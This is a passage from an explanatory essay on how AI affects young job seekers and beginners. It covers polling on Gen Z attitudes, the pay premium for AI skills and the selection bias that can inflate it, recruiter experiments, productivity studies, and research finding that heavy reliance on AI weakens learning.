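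Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski told Axios in *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest. He thinks worse prospects for entry-level workers may be driving the anger. His guess is plausible, because the oldest members have been looking for work while firms hired fewer beginners.

Eight in ten of Gallup's respondents also thought it likely that AI will make learning harder. Adults were more likely to think so (83%) than schoolchildren (74%). The question described AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster", which may have nudged people toward that answer. The share who agreed that AI helps them finish work faster fell from 66% to 56%. Among those with jobs, 48% said the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits, and 15% said the benefits outweigh the risks.

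People can reasonably use AI every day and still resent it. An applicant who uses it to write better applications gains an advantage over the others, but that advantage disappears once all 300 applicants use it, and the employer then has 300 polished letters to read. Each applicant still has to use it, because anyone who stopped alone would be worse off.

### What AI skills are worth to an applicant

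Job advertisements that ask for AI skills offer about 20% more pay than comparable ones, according to research that Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) cite in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*. Economists usually estimate such a premium by fitting an equation to a large number of ads, roughly

log(advertised pay) = *b* × AI skill + occupation + place + other requirements

where "AI skill" is 1 if the ad asks for one and 0 if it doesn't. The other terms are there so that the comparison is between, say, two ads for accountants in Chicago. If *b* is 0.18, the ad that asks for AI skills offers about 20% more, because e^0.18 is about 1.2.

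The problem is selection, since the firms that ask for AI skills may be ones that pay more anyway. Suppose AI skills add nothing to anyone's pay, but rich firms like to ask for them. For the same job, rich firms post 100 ads paying $120,000 and ordinary firms post 100 ads paying $80,000. The rich firms ask for AI skills in 60 of their ads, and the ordinary firms in 20.

| | Ads from rich firms | Ads from ordinary firms | Average pay |
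|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for AI skills | 60 | 20 | $110,000 |
| Don't ask | 40 | 80 | $93,300 |

The premium comes out at 18%, even though an accountant who took an AI course would earn nothing extra at either kind of firm. Accounting for the employer would fix this example, but it wouldn't remove the effect of other differences between workers. Stephany and colleagues point out that workers with AI skills may also be more motivated or have gone to more elite universities. And "AI skills" can mean anything from building AI systems to using a chatbot, so a student who has learned to write good prompts shouldn't expect a machine-learning engineer's premium.

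In an experiment in August and September 2025, Stephany and colleagues showed 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, pairs of invented CVs and asked them to choose whom to interview. They randomly decided whether a CV mentioned AI skills, so the candidates with those skills were not systematically better in other ways.

Adding AI skills raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 8 to 15 percentage points. The effect was largest for software engineers. Recruiters chose those who only declared AI skills about 60% of the time, and those with a certificate from LinkedIn's online courses about 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected between two equal candidates if AI skills didn't matter. For graphic designers, declaring AI skills made almost no difference. Recruiters who often use AI themselves favored candidates with AI skills more strongly.

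This is good evidence that recruiters like AI skills, but they were choosing between invented candidates, so their choices had no consequences. A stricter test would be to send matched applications, with and without AI skills, to real vacancies and count the replies. The younger candidates were about 32, with a few years of experience, so the results apply better to MBA graduates than to people leaving college. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, funded the research through its AI Economy Institute.

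The advantage is probably temporary too, because adding AI skills to a CV takes a minute, and if both candidates list them, each is back to an even chance. Employers have reason to doubt such claims. In *Better Together* (2025), a study of interviews conducted by AI, about 21% of one group of applicants had listed a required coding skill but showed no sign of it in the interview.

There is some evidence from real job applications, but it concerns using AI to apply rather than having AI skills. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that workers on an online labor platform got more replies from employers after the platform gave them an AI tool for writing cover letters. Their letters stayed better matched to the jobs in later months, but the gain in replies was less steady.

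### What AI does for beginners at work

The best-known evidence that AI helps beginners comes from a system that is now very old. In *Generative AI at Work*, first released in 2023, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer service agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages from 2020. The assistant read the chat with the customer and suggested replies. Agents who had it resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. The newest and least skilled resolved 34% more, while the most experienced gained very little, presumably because they already knew what it suggested.

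Programmers also worked faster with early AI tools. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues had programmers write a small web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster. The researchers saw signs that Copilot could help people enter the profession. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

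These studies measured effects on people who already had the job, and a tool that helps a new agent do the work doesn't necessarily help the next applicant get hired. If every agent resolves 14% more problems and the number of problems stays the same, the company needs about 12% fewer agents. A tool that brings a newcomer close to a veteran's level within weeks also makes the newcomer easier to replace. Employment of young workers has since fallen in customer service, among other occupations.

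The figures are also a poor guide to 2026, because they describe an assistant that suggests replies for a person to send. A current AI agent can handle many of the conversations alone, which may leave beginners with only the hardest customers, who are the wrong ones to learn on.

### Whether help from AI slows learning

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They had 52 programmers, mostly juniors, write code with Trio, a software library none of them knew. One group had an AI assistant that could write all the code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

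The group with AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group without it, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, so they learned much less and saved little time. The result is easier to believe because Anthropic sells AI coding tools and had little reason to want it.

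How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had one. Twelve people who relied on it heavily, letting it write the code or fix their mistakes, averaged about 33% on the quiz. Another 12 who asked it to explain things averaged about 69%, slightly better than the people who had no AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, and better programmers may ask better questions. Both groups were also very small.

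Larger experiments found effects in the same direction. The table shows results from those that Fan (2026) reviews in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Some of these experiments measure scores in standard deviations. A gain of 0.27 standard deviations moves an average person ahead of about 61% of the others, and a gain of 0.98 moves them ahead of about 84%.

| Who took part | What AI did | Later performance without AI |
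|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 high school students in mathematics | Answered questions freely | 17% lower |
| Other students in the same experiment | Gave hints, not solutions | No detectable difference |
| 120 people studying a topic | Whatever they asked, without limits | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| 1,222 people in several trials | Helped on request | 0.42 standard deviations lower, mainly among those who asked for solutions |
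| 211 people in a supervised test | Helped on request | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| 968 people practicing empathic conversation | Judged and guided their attempts | 0.98 standard deviations higher |

People could easily miss the problem. High school students with the unrestricted AI did 48% better on practice problems than students without it, so they would have had good reason to think they were learning until they took the exam.

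People seem to learn when they do the thinking and AI comments on it, but not when AI does the thinking. Fan considers this likely but not established. The experiments assigned people to different kinds of AI rather than different ways of using it, and none followed people through years of work. Students told to struggle entirely alone don't always do best either. In another trial in Fan's review, students who got only questions to reflect on were much less likely to improve their work than students who also got direct suggestions.

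When the assistant in the customer service study went down, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before it arrived. They had apparently learned from months of reading good replies.

How much the lost learning matters depends on which skills employers will still pay for. If AI keeps writing most code, junior programmers won't need to remember how Trio works. But somebody will still have to notice when the code is wrong, and the people who delegated most to AI did badly at that.

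### What "embracing AI" could mean

A young person could embrace AI by using it for ordinary work, building things with it, taking a job at an AI company or founding one. Nearly all of the experiments on beginners test ordinary use over hours or months. None shows whether a 23-year-old who uses AI heavily is better paid at 33.

A working product is harder to fake than a line on a CV. A student who has made a scheduling tool that three dental practices pay for can show it to a recruiter, and has also learned something about how those practices work. Such a product seems likely to impress employers more than a certificate does, but this is a guess, because Stephany and colleagues tested only claims and certificates.

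These experiments don't help someone considering a job at an AI company, because nobody assigns people to employers at random. The closest evidence on that choice still comes from French technology recruits of the dot-com years. The experiments on founders are closer to what Altman recommended, but all the participants had already started a business.
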